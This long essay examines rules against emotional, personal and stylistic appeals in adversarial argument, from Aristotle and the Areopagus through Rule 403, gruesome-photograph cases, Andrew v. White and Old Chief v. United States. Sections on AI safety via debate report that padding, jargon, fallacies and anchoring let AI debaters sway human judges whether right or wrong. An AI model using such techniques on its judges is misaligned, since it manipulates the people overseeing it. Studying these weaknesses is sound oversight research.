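# Restricting emotional, personal and stylistic appeals in adversarial argument

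## What is being restricted, and when a restriction helps

In adversarial argument, two advocates present opposing cases to a judge, who decides between them. Examples include jury trials, debating competitions, and a method of supervising AI in which two models argue and a person picks the winner. "Judge" here means whoever makes the decision, whether a juror, a court, a debate adjudicator, a human rater or an AI model.

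Advocates want to win, and they usually know more about the matter than the judge does. A lawyer may have worked on a case for months before the jurors hear any of it. This gap is a large part of the reason for having advocates, since each side has a motive to reveal what the other would rather hide. But it also means that an advocate who cannot win on the facts may still win by upsetting the judge, attacking the opponent's character or simply writing better. Courts, parliaments and debating societies have all made rules against some of these tactics.

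### Three kinds of appeal

Suppose two advocates disagree about whether a factory's waste has made a river unsafe to swim in, and the judge has never tested water. An emotional appeal tries to support a claim by evoking a feeling in the judge, such as fear, pity or anger. The advocate against the factory might hold up a photograph of a sick child without evidence that the child ever went near the river. An ad hominem, or personal attack, targets the person who makes a claim instead of the claim. The factory's advocate might answer the water tests by pointing out that the chemist who ran them cheated on her husband. A stylistic appeal persuades through wording, length, tone or formatting instead of content, as when an advocate spreads a two-line test result over a page of technical terms.

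These definitions describe how an appeal works but leave open how much it should count. If the chemist had faked results before, an attack on her would bear directly on the tests. If the child had fallen ill the day after swimming, the photograph would at least accompany a relevant fact.

There is some evidence that presentation alone can shift a verdict. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had AI models debate four detective stories with known culprits, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's speeches using one of four techniques: padding, jargon, logical fallacies, or anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to rely on the first information they see. Each of 369 people judged one debate. The techniques moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that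 used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong.

The figure describes techniques picked for their promise rather than ordinary wordiness, because the researchers kept only manipulated debates that had already swayed at least one of six AI judges. The estimates for the four individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant on its own. Only padding and jargon are matters of style in the sense used here, and the padded speeches also contained an extra supporting reason.

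### Aristotle and the bent ruler

Aristotle made a similar division in the fourth century BC. In *Rhetoric*, he named three means by which a speech persuades. Logos is the argument itself, whether it proves its point or only appears to. Ethos is the speaker's character as it appears in the speech. Pathos is the emotion the speech stirs in its hearers.

In Aristotle's terms, an emotional appeal is pathos. A personal attack also works through ethos, but by damaging the opponent's credibility instead of building the speaker's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* (2002) lists practical intelligence, a virtuous character and good will towards the audience as the qualities a speaker must display to be credible. An attacker can dispute any of these by calling the opponent foolish, immoral or in someone else's pay. Style is not one of Aristotle's three means of persuasion.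 He discusses it in Book III of the *Rhetoric*, which may have begun as a separate work.

Aristotle complains at the start of the *Rhetoric* (1354a) that earlier handbooks taught speakers how to arouse prejudice, pity and anger, but not how to prove their case. He argues that such feelings have no connection with the facts, and that arousing them is merely a personal appeal to the person judging the case. He compares moving a juror to anger, envy or pity to warping a carpenter's rule before using it. The comparison is a good one because a warped rule spoils more than one measurement, and an angry juror may misjudge the sound arguments as well.

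Aristotle also thought that jurors need more protection than citizens in the assembly. Because citizens in the assembly decide matters that affect their own interests, he thought they were well able to guard against irrelevant talk. Jurors decide other people's affairs and listen for their own satisfaction, so in his view they "surrender themselves to the disputants instead of judging between them".

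His model court was the Areopagus, which tried intentional homicide, wounding, arson and poisoning in Athens and forbade speakers to stray from the subject. Lanni (2000) used surviving speeches and later reports to reconstruct how the ban worked in *The Homicide Courts and the Dikasteria* (the dikasteria were the ordinary popular courts, with mass juries). The judges of the Areopagus were former magistrates who served for life, perhaps 145 to 175 of them, with a median age somewhere in the fifties. Speakers could not list their services to the city or attack an opponent's character, and one ancient writer adds that emotional appeals and introductions were also forbidden. Nobody knows how strictly the court enforced these rules, though a very late source describes a herald silencing speakers who digressed.

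Six speeches written for the Areopagus and its sister homicide courts survive, and Lanni found only three passages in them where a speaker praises his own record or attacks his opponent's character. In two of the three, the speaker invokes the rule and stops himself. One litigant criticizes his opponent's military service, then says he could say much more but the law forbids it, which Lanni compares to a modern trial lawyer deliberately mentioning inadmissible evidence. Pleas for pity, however, appear regularly, and the court seems to have tolerated them. Six speeches are a small sample, but they suggest that the ban restrained boasting and slander more than it restrained pleas for pity. The popular courts never adopted the ban, even though their own litigants praised it. Lanni's tentative explanation is that Athenians valued wide participation and juries' freedom to temper the law with equity.

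Aristotle compared emotional appeals to a warped ruler, then spent ten chapters of Book II on emotions such as anger, fear, shame, pity and envy, and how to arouse them. He explained at the start of that book that rhetoric exists to affect decisions, so a speaker must attend to more than the argument.

Some scholars have concluded that the two passages contradict each other. Others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, think Aristotle was objecting to ready-made devices for stirring feeling that had nothing to do with the case. The method in Book II is different. Aristotle defines anger, roughly, as a painful desire for revenge for an undeserved slight, so a speaker who wants an angry jury must persuade the jurors that the victim was slighted and did not deserve it. He can do that without leaving the subject. On this reading, Aristotle objects only to feeling that doesn't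 come from the facts in dispute, while a rule that bans all feeling would also exclude feeling that does.

### AI debate and the missing answer key

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei of OpenAI proposed using adversarial argument on questions that people cannot answer unaided. They worried that AI systems would come to give answers too complicated for a person to check. In their proposed game, AI debate, two AI models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human then decides which of them said the most useful true thing. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors, and the human needs to judge only the last point in dispute. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In a small first experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise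 handwritten digits from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time.

In that experiment, the researchers knew which digit each image showed, so they could count how often honesty won. Mathematical answers are nearly as easy to check, because a dispute about a proof can narrow to a single line that the judge can verify, and a false line stays false however movingly somebody defends it. A dispute about whether it is wrong to break a promise to spare a friend grief can also narrow, but the judge has to weigh the point that remains. There is no agreed list of correct moral answers to check the verdict against, so if the judge's weighing is skewed, nobody has an independent standard to show it.

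Irving and colleagues thought it easy to believe that debate works for telling pictures of cats from pictures of dogs but doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They asked whether arguments could correct moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with. They also described how emotion might lead the judge to the wrong decision. In their example, Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker point is misleading. Alice should win, because in their version of debate a flaw in one argument is enough to lose, but the judge may still side with Bob because the other point moved him.

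### A test for exclusion

Whether a restriction helps depends on the judge as much as on the appeal. The evidential weight of an item, which lawyers call its probative value, is how far it should move a well-informed judge. It is measured by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the item would turn up if the claim is true divided by the probability that it would turn up if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds the judge gave the claim beforehand by this ratio gives the odds the judge should give it afterwards. The legal scholar Richard Lempert applied this approach to trial evidence in *Modeling Relevance* (1977), and likelihood ratios have since become a common measure of the relevance of evidence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*.

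Excluding an appeal helps when hearing it would leave the judge further from the right estimate than they would be if they ignored it. This test applies to every restriction discussed below.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a judge initially thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true. A certain kind of appeal is available to an advocate with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5 to 1, so a judge who hears the appeal should raise the estimate to 60%.

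| What the judge does | Ratio the judge applies | Estimate | Distance from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never hears the appeal | 1 to 1 | 50% | 10 points |
| Weighs it correctly | 1.5 to 1 | 60% | 0 points |
| Overrates it somewhat | 2 to 1 | 67% | 7 points |
| Overrates it badly | 4 to 1 | 80% | 20 points |

Exclusion is better for the judge who lands on 80%, because 50% is closer to the correct probability. The judge who lands on 67% also overreacts, but still does better with the appeal than without it. The break-even point is 70%, which a judge reaches by treating the appeal as evidence of about 2.3 to 1. A case for exclusion therefore has to show that people give an appeal so much weight that they would do better knowing nothing about it, not just that they give it too much.

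The stronger the evidence in an appeal, the harder it is for a judge's overreaction to do more harm than excluding it. Suppose the judge starts at 50% and the appeal should raise the estimate to 75%. A judge who becomes certain is then 25 points out, as is a judge who never hears the appeal. Anyone who thinks false certainty is worse than an equal error elsewhere on the scale will accept a smaller overreaction as grounds for exclusion. Exclusion also removes the information a judge could get from an appeal's absence. If advocates always use the appeal when they have it, its absence should lower the judge's estimate from 50% to 40%, but a judge who knows that the rules forbid it learns nothing from not hearing it.

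An appeal that both sides can make equally well has no evidential weight. If a gifted writer can make either case moving, a moving speech is just as likely when the claim is false as when it is true. The likelihood ratio is 1 to 1, so an estimate that starts at 50% should stay there. Padding and jargon have almost no evidential weight either, since a debater can use them to accuse an innocent suspect as easily as to accuse the culprit.

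A researcher can test the effect of an appeal such as ornate style without knowing which side is right. They can give the style to each side in turn and measure how much the verdicts follow it. Liu and colleagues calculated their 8.6 points using only which side had the technique and which side the participant chose. Appeals to pity are harder to assess, because the same experiment would show how much a tearful passage moves judges but not how much it should. That depends on whether such passages are more likely when the claim is true, and moral questions have no list of true claims to check against. The main dispute over these rules is whether a feeling can itself be evidence about right and wrong.

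Most judges, however, give verdicts rather than percentages, so an error matters only if it changes the verdict. If a court convicts at anything above 75%, the judge at 80% convicts where the right estimate of 60% would have led to acquittal. The judge at 67% still acquits, so that error does no harm. Excluding an item can also sometimes help even when nobody would have overrated it. In a formal model by Lester, Persico and Visschers (2008), processing evidence takes effort, so a court that excludes one item can get jurors to attend to others that are more informative. This result is theoretical and depends on how scarce jurors' attention really is.

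### Five ways of restricting an appeal

Exclusion is the bluntest of five ways to restrict these appeals. They differ mainly in when they apply and in what the judge still sees.

- Exclude the appeal, so that the judge never meets it. The Areopagus aimed at this, and so do modern courts when they keep out evidence for fear of what American law calls unfair prejudice. Whatever evidential weight the item had is lost with it.
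- Substitute something duller that proves the same point. A written statement that a wound was fatal might stand in for a photograph of the wound.
- Instruct the judge to use the appeal for one purpose only, or to disregard it. Irving and colleagues lean on instructions: they would tell the human judge to punish a misleading statement once the other debater has exposed it. This keeps all the information in play, but it works only if people can do as they are told.
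- Rewrite the argument in plain, unemotional language before the judge reads it. Neutral rewriting, as it will be called from here on, is meant to keep the content and drop the rest, and it hands a good deal of power to whoever does the rewriting.
- Correct the verdict statistically. The judge sees everything, and the adjustment comes afterwards. In the board game Go the second player receives 6.5 extra points, known as komi, to make up for moving second, and Irving and colleagues suggested the same remedy in case the order of speaking gave one debater an advantage. They did not know how to get fine enough scores out of human judges. One could treat wordiness in the same way, by measuring how much it helps and taking that much off the wordier side's score. Over many debates the bias would cancel out, though nobody could say which particular verdicts it had changed.

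## Excluding evidence that inflames: Rule 403 and gruesome photographs

The Areopagus put whole topics off limits, whereas American courts mostly let the trial judge decide what to exclude, one item of evidence at a time. The judge's main tool is Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which lets the judge exclude relevant evidence if a danger such as unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its probative value. Congress enacted the Federal Rules in 1975, and most states have since copied them in some form.

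### How a judge applies the rule

The judge first decides whether the evidence is relevant, meaning that it makes some fact that matters to the case more or less probable. Even a slight change is enough, so any likelihood ratio other than 1 to 1 qualifies. The judge excludes irrelevant evidence without any balancing. Relevant evidence is presumed admissible, and the side seeking to exclude it has to give a reason.

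The judge then estimates how much the evidence proves. Imwinkelried (1988), in *The Meaning of Probative Value and Prejudice in Federal Rule of Evidence*, found general agreement that a judge may consider how vague the evidence is, how many inferences separate it from the fact in dispute, and how strong those inferences are. In an example he borrows, Duncan is on trial for murdering Mr Wilson, and the prosecutor offers a love letter that Duncan sent to Mrs Wilson. The letter is relevant but doesn't prove much, because jurors must infer that Duncan loved her, that he wanted her to himself, that he wanted her husband gone, that he planned to kill him, and that he carried out the plan. If each step had an 80% chance of following from the one before (an invented figure), all five would hold only about a third of the time.

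Most courts don't let the judge discount evidence at this stage because the witness seems untrustworthy. They leave that to the jury.

The dangers listed in Rule 403 are unfair prejudice, confusing the issues, misleading the jury, undue delay, wasting time and needless repetition. In a note reprinted in Justia's *Rule 403* (2013), the drafters define unfair prejudice as "an undue tendency to suggest decision on an improper basis", which they say is commonly, though not always, an emotional one.

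The word "unfair" matters because all useful evidence harms one side's case. A fingerprint on a murder weapon may ruin the defence, but it does so by showing that the defendant held the weapon. UNC School of Government's *Prejudice, Confusion, Waste of Time [Rule 403]*, a guide to North Carolina's matching rule, explains that any evidence that tends to show guilt is prejudicial to the defence, and that this alone is not a reason to exclude it. The guide also cites a 1981 North Carolina court decision that evidence may be admissible even if it arouses the jury's emotions.

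Upsetting evidence can lead a jury to the wrong verdict in two ways. Jurors may give it too much weight. Or they may weigh it correctly but convict despite their doubts, because the crime horrifies them and they would rather jail an innocent man than free a guilty one. Jurors who do this have lowered the standard of proof, which the law doesn't allow.

Finally, the judge compares the danger with the probative value. Rule 403 allows exclusion only if the danger substantially outweighs the value, so a judge who thinks the danger is slightly greater must still admit the evidence. A judge who follows the rule will therefore knowingly admit some evidence that probably leaves the jury a little worse off. One defence of favouring admission is that the judge is guessing how jurors will react, and a wrong guess in favour of exclusion deprives them of real information.

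The judge also has remedies milder than exclusion. The drafters told courts to consider whether a limiting instruction, which tells jurors to use an item for one purpose only or to disregard it, would work. Courts may also consider whether other evidence could prove the same point.

### A photograph of the victim

Suppose a man is on trial for stabbing his neighbour to death, and the prosecutor offers a colour photograph of the body with fourteen wounds. What the photograph proves depends on the defence. If the man says he was in another city, it proves almost nothing against him, since the body would look the same whoever held the knife. If he says he struck once in self-defence, the photograph could destroy his defence by showing the other thirteen wounds.

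In *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court approved of judging an item's probative value in light of the alternatives. Suppose a pathologist can draw the wounds on an outline of a body, and their number and position are three times as likely on the prosecutor's account as on the defendant's. The diagram conveys nearly all of that 3 to 1 likelihood ratio. A photograph shown afterwards might add a little about the angle of the cuts, perhaps another 1.1 to 1, but it would horrify the jurors just as much as if they had never seen the diagram. The judge should therefore weigh the horror against only the 1.1 to 1 that the photograph adds.

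As a compromise, the judge could admit a black-and-white print, which shows the shape of the wounds without their colour. That works well if the dispute is about where the knife went in, but poorly if it is about the age of a bruise, which a doctor may judge partly by colour. The judge could also crop the picture, or admit only two of twenty photographs because the other eighteen repeat the same point.

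In practice, courts often admit upsetting evidence. *Tell Us a Story but Don't Make it a Good One* (Koehlert-Page, 2015) describes *United States v. Cockerham* (1973), in which the defendant accepted every fact about his murder of a seven-year-old girl and argued only that he was insane. Prosecutors still described her neck wound to the jury in detail. The appeals court questioned whether that was advisable but upheld it, partly because how he killed her was evidence against insanity. In a Tennessee case, *State v. Smith* (1993), a sheriff testified that the blood on the floor of a village shop was about an inch deep. The court called the evidence essential to the prosecution and said it was not gruesome in any way.

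Some gruesome photographs fail the first requirement, relevance. In *Spears v. Mullin* (2003), a federal appeals court found photographs irrelevant because they did not "support, clarify, or illustrate" other testimony about the prosecution's theory (cited in Bacharach, 2026, *Andrew v. Tinsley*).

Koehlert-Page criticizes how judges explain these rulings. When they admit upsetting evidence, they tend not to mention emotion, and when they exclude it, they often name emotion as the problem. In the Tennessee ruling, for example, the court denied that the evidence was gruesome, when it could have said that an inch of blood is gruesome and also relevant. She argues that the real problem is marginally relevant evidence that stirs strong feelings about something irrelevant.

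Koehlert-Page also thinks judges should admit how much they are guessing. In *State v. Guthrie* (1995), a restaurant dishwasher in West Virginia stabbed a colleague who had flicked him on the nose with a towel. The defence called him a quiet, Bible-reading man. In response, the prosecutor asked the dishwasher's father whether his son thought that whites were better than blacks and men better than women, and whether he and his son had discussed the Ku Klux Klan. The state's highest court threw out the first-degree murder conviction because of those questions. She points out that the Bible-reading was no more relevant than the bigotry, and that the court could only speculate about which would sway the jury more.

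Koehlert-Page accepts that the outcomes of these cases can mostly be reconciled, so she proposes that judges write clearer opinions, not that courts adopt a new rule. This modest reform is probably worth making, because lawyers who read that emotion is the danger will learn to remove feeling from a case, when it would be better to connect the feeling to a disputed fact. Similarly, on one reading, Aristotle objected only to feelings that had nothing to do with the case.

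### When the evidence makes the whole trial unfair

A state prisoner can't go to a federal court merely because a state judge misapplied a rule of evidence, such as the state's copy of Rule 403. The prisoner has to show a breach of the Constitution. In *Andrew v. White*, decided on 21 January 2025, the US Supreme Court confirmed that admitting inflammatory evidence can be such a breach.

Rob Andrew was shot dead in his garage in Oklahoma in November 2001. James Pavatt, who was having an affair with Andrew's wife Brenda, confessed to the shooting and said she had no part in it. Prosecutors tried her in 2004 for planning the murder with him. They had a substantial case, but they also questioned witnesses about her sexual partners over two decades, her clothes, and how often she had sex in her car. One witness recalled somebody in a restaurant calling her a "hoochie". In closing, a prosecutor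 held up thong underwear from her luggage and asked whether a grieving widow would pack it. The jury convicted her and sentenced her to death.

The trial judge had admitted this kind of evidence as relevant to the defendant's ability to manipulate men. Oklahoma's highest criminal court wrote that it was struggling to find any relevance beyond showing her character, and the state conceded that most of the evidence was irrelevant. The court still upheld the verdict because it thought the remaining evidence was overwhelming.

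Her challenge then had to satisfy a 1996 federal statute, which lets a federal court set aside a state court's decision on federal law only if the decision contradicted, or unreasonably applied, law that the Supreme Court had already clearly established. The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, had found no such law on prejudicial evidence. The justices disagreed by seven votes to two, according to SCOTUSblog's *Andrew v. White*. They held that *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), a case about victim impact evidence, had clearly established that the constitutional guarantee of due process forbids evidence so unduly prejudicial that it makes a trial fundamentally unfair.

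The justices sent the case back without deciding whether Andrew's trial had been unfair. They told the Tenth Circuit to consider how relevant the evidence was, how much it had prejudiced her, and whether the trial judge had given any instruction to soften its effect. Justice Thomas, dissenting with Justice Gorsuch, called the passage in *Payne* a one-sentence caveat. He also argued that the evidence of her affairs had a purpose. Two former lovers testified that she had told them she wanted her husband dead, and the affairs helped explain why she would confide in them.

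The Harvard Law Review's commentary on the case, *Andrew v. White* (2025), concludes that the majority stretched earlier law further than it admitted. The most relevant precedents concerned sentencing, but most of the misconduct Andrew alleged took place during the guilt phase of the trial. The commentary suggests that the facts may have moved the justices. If so, their own indignation contributed to a ruling against inflammatory evidence, though they were indignant about the unfairness they had to assess.

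In January 2026 a Tenth Circuit panel ruled against Andrew again. Judge Bacharach wrote the opinion, although he had dissented in her favour in 2023, when he said that prosecutors had portrayed her as "a scarlet woman, a modern Jezebel". By 2026 only one of her claims was left, and the standard of review strongly favoured the state. The panel had to decide whether any fair-minded judge could think the trial fair.

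Bacharach agreed that Andrew's revealing clothes and flirting couldn't rationally bear on whether she had plotted to kill her husband, Rob. But he listed 24 other pieces of evidence. Andrew had asked Pavatt whether he would kill Rob. The two had forged Rob's signature to get control of his life insurance. Experts for both sides thought the gunshot wound in her arm had been staged, and she had left for Mexico with Pavatt before the funeral.

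The panel also contrasted Andrew's case with *Buck v. Davis* (2017), in which a psychologist had told a sentencing jury that being black made the defendant more likely to be dangerous, and the jury had to decide whether he would be dangerous in the future. The panel held that a stereotype about promiscuous women did not match the question of whether Andrew had conspired to murder. The trial judge had refused Andrew's request for an instruction, but the panel thought the strength of the other evidence made up for the lack of one.

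In August 2026, the full Tenth Circuit declined to rehear *Andrew v. Tinsley* (2026). Judge Federico, the only judge to record a dissent, argued that the panel had the principle backwards. Irrelevant evidence is dangerous because it draws the jury away from the central question, he reasoned, so its irrelevance to that question can't make it harmless. I think the panel needed a different argument to call the evidence harmless, and it had one in the strength of the other evidence.

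That argument works better for the conviction than for the death sentence. If the other evidence was well past the threshold for proving guilt, the underwear could not have changed the verdict. Sentencing has no such threshold. Oklahoma jurors must weigh the aggravating circumstances of a murder against any reasons for mercy, and contempt for the defendant can affect that weighing however strong the proof of guilt. Federico noted that the panel never discussed this balance. One of the Oklahoma judges had made a similar point in 2007, when she could not agree that the evidence had no effect on the jury's choice between life and death.

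Andrew petitioned the Supreme Court again on 25 September 2026. Five groups filed briefs supporting her on 29 October, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Diverse Amici File Briefs in Support of Brenda Andrew* (2026). *Oklahoma's only woman on death row says gender bias tainted trial* (Rose, 2026) reported that the justices were likely to consider the petition at their 4 December conference.

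Poggio (2026), in *High Court Ruling On Sexist Prosecution Has Broad Impact*, counted well over 100 decisions in other defendants' cases that had cited the 2025 ruling by May 2026. Most of those courts refused relief. Jeffrey Bellin, who teaches evidence law at Vanderbilt, calls it a "constitutional backstop" to the ordinary rules and expects challenges based on the ruling to succeed rarely.

Some of the successes had little to do with inflammatory evidence. In *Chandler v. Brown*, another federal appeals court cited the ruling when it granted relief to a Michigan man convicted of sexually assaulting a foster child. The trial court had made his trial unfair by excluding evidence, including records that the child had a history of false allegations.

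### What photographs do to mock jurors

The judges in all these cases had to guess how jurors would react. Psychologists have tried to measure those reactions by giving volunteers the same fictional trial with and without the upsetting material.

Pace University's *Emotional Influence in the Courtroom* describes a 1997 experiment by Kevin Douglas and colleagues in which participants read a transcript of the trial of a man accused of stabbing his former girlfriend to death. Those who also saw graphic photographs of the scene and the body were more than twice as likely to vote guilty. In a 2004 experiment, David Bright and Jane Goodman-Delahunty described the killing in words, without photographs. The evidence against the defendant was weak and circumstantial, but mock jurors who learned that the killing was gruesome convicted significantly more often.

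*Gruesome Evidence and Emotion* (Bright and Goodman-Delahunty, 2006) tested photographs and verbal evidence together on 102 people eligible for jury service. Participants saw gruesome photographs, neutral ones or none, and the verbal evidence was either gruesome or plain. About 9% of those who saw no photographs convicted, compared with roughly 40% of those who saw them. The gruesome photographs made people angrier with the defendant, and angrier people gave more weight to the prosecution's evidence. This suggests that anger distorted their view of the facts rather than only lowering their standard of proof.

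But the neutral photographs raised convictions about as much as the gruesome ones did. If that result is right, part of the effect comes from having pictures at all, and a judge who replaces a gruesome photograph with a neutral one may change the verdict less than expected. The gruesome verbal evidence had no effect on convictions, unlike in the experiment two years earlier. Each photograph group had only about 34 people, so none of these figures is very precise.

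Results on colour conflict as well. Jessica Salerno reported in *Seeing Red* (2017) that gruesome photographs in colour increased convictions by provoking disgust, while black-and-white versions did not. That supports ordering black-and-white prints. In the 1997 experiment, however, black-and-white photographs raised convictions much as colour ones did. A 2018 meta-analysis by Rebecca Grady and colleagues found an average effect on verdicts much smaller than the jump from 9% to 40%.

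Mock jury studies also differ from real trials. Many participants decide alone, after reading for an hour or less, and their verdicts don't send anyone to prison. Real jurors hear days of other evidence and then deliberate together, which might dilute a photograph's effect or spread one juror's anger to the rest. Researchers also often choose a weak or balanced case, because a photograph can't change many verdicts when everybody would convict anyway. We can therefore infer little from their results about a trial like Andrew's, which had 24 other pieces of evidence.

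These experiments are also hard to use as a justification for exclusion because, as with appeals to pity, they measure how far a photograph moves verdicts but not how far it should. A rise in convictions is clearly an error if the photograph is irrelevant to the disputed point, as when everyone agrees how the victim died and the only question is who did it. But if the wounds bear on intent, a sensible jury should be somewhat more likely to convict after seeing them.

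### Telling jurors to disregard what they saw

Judges sometimes need to exclude a gruesome photograph because jurors may be unable to follow an instruction to use it only for a limited purpose, such as locating the wounds. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand described a limiting instruction as asking jurors for a mental feat "beyond, not only their powers, but anybody's else".

Nancy Steblay and colleagues (2006) reviewed 48 studies of inadmissible evidence, with 8,474 participants. They found that such evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and that telling jurors to ignore it did not reliably remove the effect. Jurors complied better when the judge explained why the evidence was inadmissible. One possible reason is that people are willing to ignore evidence they think is unreliable but reluctant to ignore evidence that seems true. If so, an explanation may help less with gruesome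 photographs, because a photograph of a real wound is usually accurate and is excluded out of concern about how jurors will react to it.

Most of these studies concern instructions to ignore a piece of evidence entirely. Jurors may find it even harder to use a photograph for one purpose but not another, because they have to keep looking at it.

Some trial judges share the doubt. In *State v. Ramirez*, a Delaware case that Poggio describes, a man stood trial for raping a 12-year-old girl. There was no forensic evidence, so the verdict depended on whom the jurors believed. A state trooper mentioned deportation in his testimony, and the girl's stepfather called the defendant a liar who used a lot of drugs. The judge told the jurors to disregard the remarks, and they convicted. He later ordered a new trial, citing *Andrew v. White*, because he worried about how the talk of deportation had affected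 them.

### Whether the judge is immune

Rule 403 depends on a judge's ability to look at a photograph and calmly estimate how it would affect jurors. Judges have training and long experience, but research gives reason to doubt that they can do this reliably.

For *Heart Versus Head* (2015), Andrew Wistrich, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Chris Guthrie tested more than 1,800 state and federal judges. They gave judges the same legal question but varied how sympathetic the person in the case was. In one case, a man had pasted a false visa into his genuine passport, and the judges had to decide whether this was forgery under the statute. Some judges read that he was a hired killer, while others read that he was a father trying to earn money for his sick daughter's treatment. Judges were more likely to rule against the killer, even though the man's motive had no bearing on what the statute meant.

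In earlier experiments, published in 2005, the same three researchers found that judges often failed to ignore information they knew was inadmissible, such as what the parties had said in settlement talks. The judges did better on some questions, such as whether police had grounds for a search whose results the judges already knew.

None of this research tested a ruling on a photograph, and the judges were deciding hypothetical cases. Bias could also lead a judge horrified by the picture to become surer of the defendant's guilt and more willing to let the jury see it, or to overestimate the danger of unfair prejudice and keep it out. A judge who has seen hundreds of such pictures may have forgotten how they look to a newcomer.

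In a jury trial, the judge's reaction to a photograph does limited harm, because the jurors decide guilt and never see what the judge excludes. When a judge sits without a jury, the same person rules on the photograph and gives the verdict. A judge who excludes the photograph has still seen it, and is in effect giving himself a limiting instruction. A court could avoid this by having a different judge rule on the photographs beforehand, but this would take a second judge's time, and that judge would not have heard the rest of the case.

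## Replacing vivid proof with a neutral statement: Old Chief v. United States

A diagram can replace a gruesome photograph only if the side with the photograph agrees or the judge orders it. In American trials, the usual substitute for vivid evidence is a stipulation, a formal agreement between the two sides that some fact is true. Prosecutors often refuse to stipulate because a fact does the defendant more harm when jurors hear the details. In *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court decided when a trial judge must make the prosecutor accept a bare admission. According to Patterson's article of the same name (1998), this was the first time the Court had limited prosecutors' freedom to refuse such offers.

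### The charge and the offer

Police arrested Johnny Lynn Old Chief in 1993 after a fight in which someone fired at least one shot. Federal prosecutors charged him with assault with a dangerous weapon, using a gun in a violent crime, and possessing a gun as a convicted felon. The statute behind the last charge bars people from having a gun if they have been convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, though some business offences and minor state crimes don't count.

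Old Chief had a conviction that counted. In December 1988 he had assaulted Rory Dean Fenner and seriously injured him, and a court had sentenced him to five years. The jurors now had to decide whether he had committed an armed assault, and he didn't want them to hear about the earlier assault. He therefore offered to admit that he had been convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, and asked the judge to tell the jurors only that.

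The prosecutor refused to stipulate, and the trial judge ruled, "If he doesn't want to stipulate, he doesn't have to." Jurors then learned the name of the crime, the victim and the sentence from the court record, and they convicted Old Chief on every count. The appeals court upheld the verdict because it thought a stipulation was not proof and so should not be weighed under Rule 403. The Supreme Court reversed, five to four.

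### Why the admission was enough

Old Chief argued that the name of his earlier crime was irrelevant. Justice Souter, writing for the majority, disagreed because a record of a conviction for serious assault makes it more probable that the defendant is a felon, which is all that relevance requires.

The danger was that jurors might also use the record to infer that a man who had assaulted one person had probably assaulted another, or might convict him despite their doubts because they thought he belonged in prison anyway. Souter quoted a 1948 opinion in which Justice Jackson explained that courts exclude a defendant's criminal past, even though it has some value as evidence, because it is "said to weigh too much with the jury". That is the right kind of argument for exclusion, though Jackson based it on the courts' practical experience and had no measurements of how jurors behave.

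Souter also explained why a judge should weigh that danger only against what an item adds beyond the available alternatives, as with the photograph and the diagram. If judges considered each item alone, a prosecutor would have every reason to offer the most inflammatory proof, because at worst the judge would exclude it and the prosecutor could use the duller version instead.

Old Chief's record added nothing to his admission that he had a qualifying felony conviction. The statute treats all such felonies alike, and Souter repeated another court's remark that they range from possessing undersized lobsters to the most aggravated murder. Once the jurors knew that Old Chief had committed one of them, the details had a likelihood ratio of 1 to 1 on whether he was a felon, so any risk of prejudice outweighed their value as evidence.

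### Why prosecutors otherwise choose their own evidence

The majority confined its ruling to proof that a defendant is a felon. For nearly everything else, it endorsed the older rule that a defendant can't keep evidence from the jury by conceding what it proves.

One piece of evidence usually proves several things. A witness who describes a shooting may establish who fired and also reveal whether the shooter was angry, frightened or calm. If the defendant admits only that he fired, the jurors don't hear the rest. Souter wrote that jurors expect to see a gun in a gun case and may hold its absence against the prosecutor. If witnesses have been describing an evening hour by hour and a lawyer suddenly reads out an agreed statement, the jurors may wonder what the lawyers are hiding.

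Souter also argued that prosecutors may use evidence "to convince the jurors that a guilty verdict would be morally reasonable", as well as to prove each element of the crime. "A syllogism is not a story," he wrote. Sending someone to prison is hard, and in his view jurors may lack the resolve to do it if they hear only a list of abstract propositions, even when those propositions prove guilt. A concrete account of what the defendant thought and did shows them why the law forbids such conduct.

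This argument is harder to reconcile with Rule 403 than the others. A story can strengthen jurors' resolve to convict without making guilt more probable. That helps if they would otherwise find the proof thin and acquit someone the prosecutor had proved guilty. But if they would have applied the right standard without it, the story may lead them to convict on less proof than the law requires, which the rule is partly meant to prevent. Souter gave no evidence about which mistake is more common.

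Although Johnny Old Chief won his case, lower courts have since relied on this part of the opinion to let prosecutors turn down other defendants' offers to concede facts. Griffin (2013), in *Narrative, Truth, and Trial*, cites *United States v. McCourt* (2006), in which the defendant agreed that the people in pornographic photographs were minors. The appeals court relied on *Old Chief* to approve showing the photographs to the jury anyway.

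Defendants can lose even when the issue is felon status. In *U.S. v. Harris*, an appeals court held that any error in rejecting the defendant's offer was harmless, according to Punch and Jurists' *U.S. v. Harris* (1998). In a dissent reproduced by FindLaw, Judge Heaney objected that the jurors had heard the number and nature of four earlier felonies.

### The dissent's reply

Justice O'Connor, writing for the four dissenters, denied that direct proof of an element of the crime could be unfair. She argued that courts convict people of particular crimes, not of "a crime" in the abstract. She noted that prosecutors could show the jury the pistol Old Chief had carried, although any gun would have satisfied the statute, and that in a murder trial they could name the victim, even if he was a beloved public figure. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the pistol and the murder victim are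 part of the events on trial, and the 1988 assault was not.

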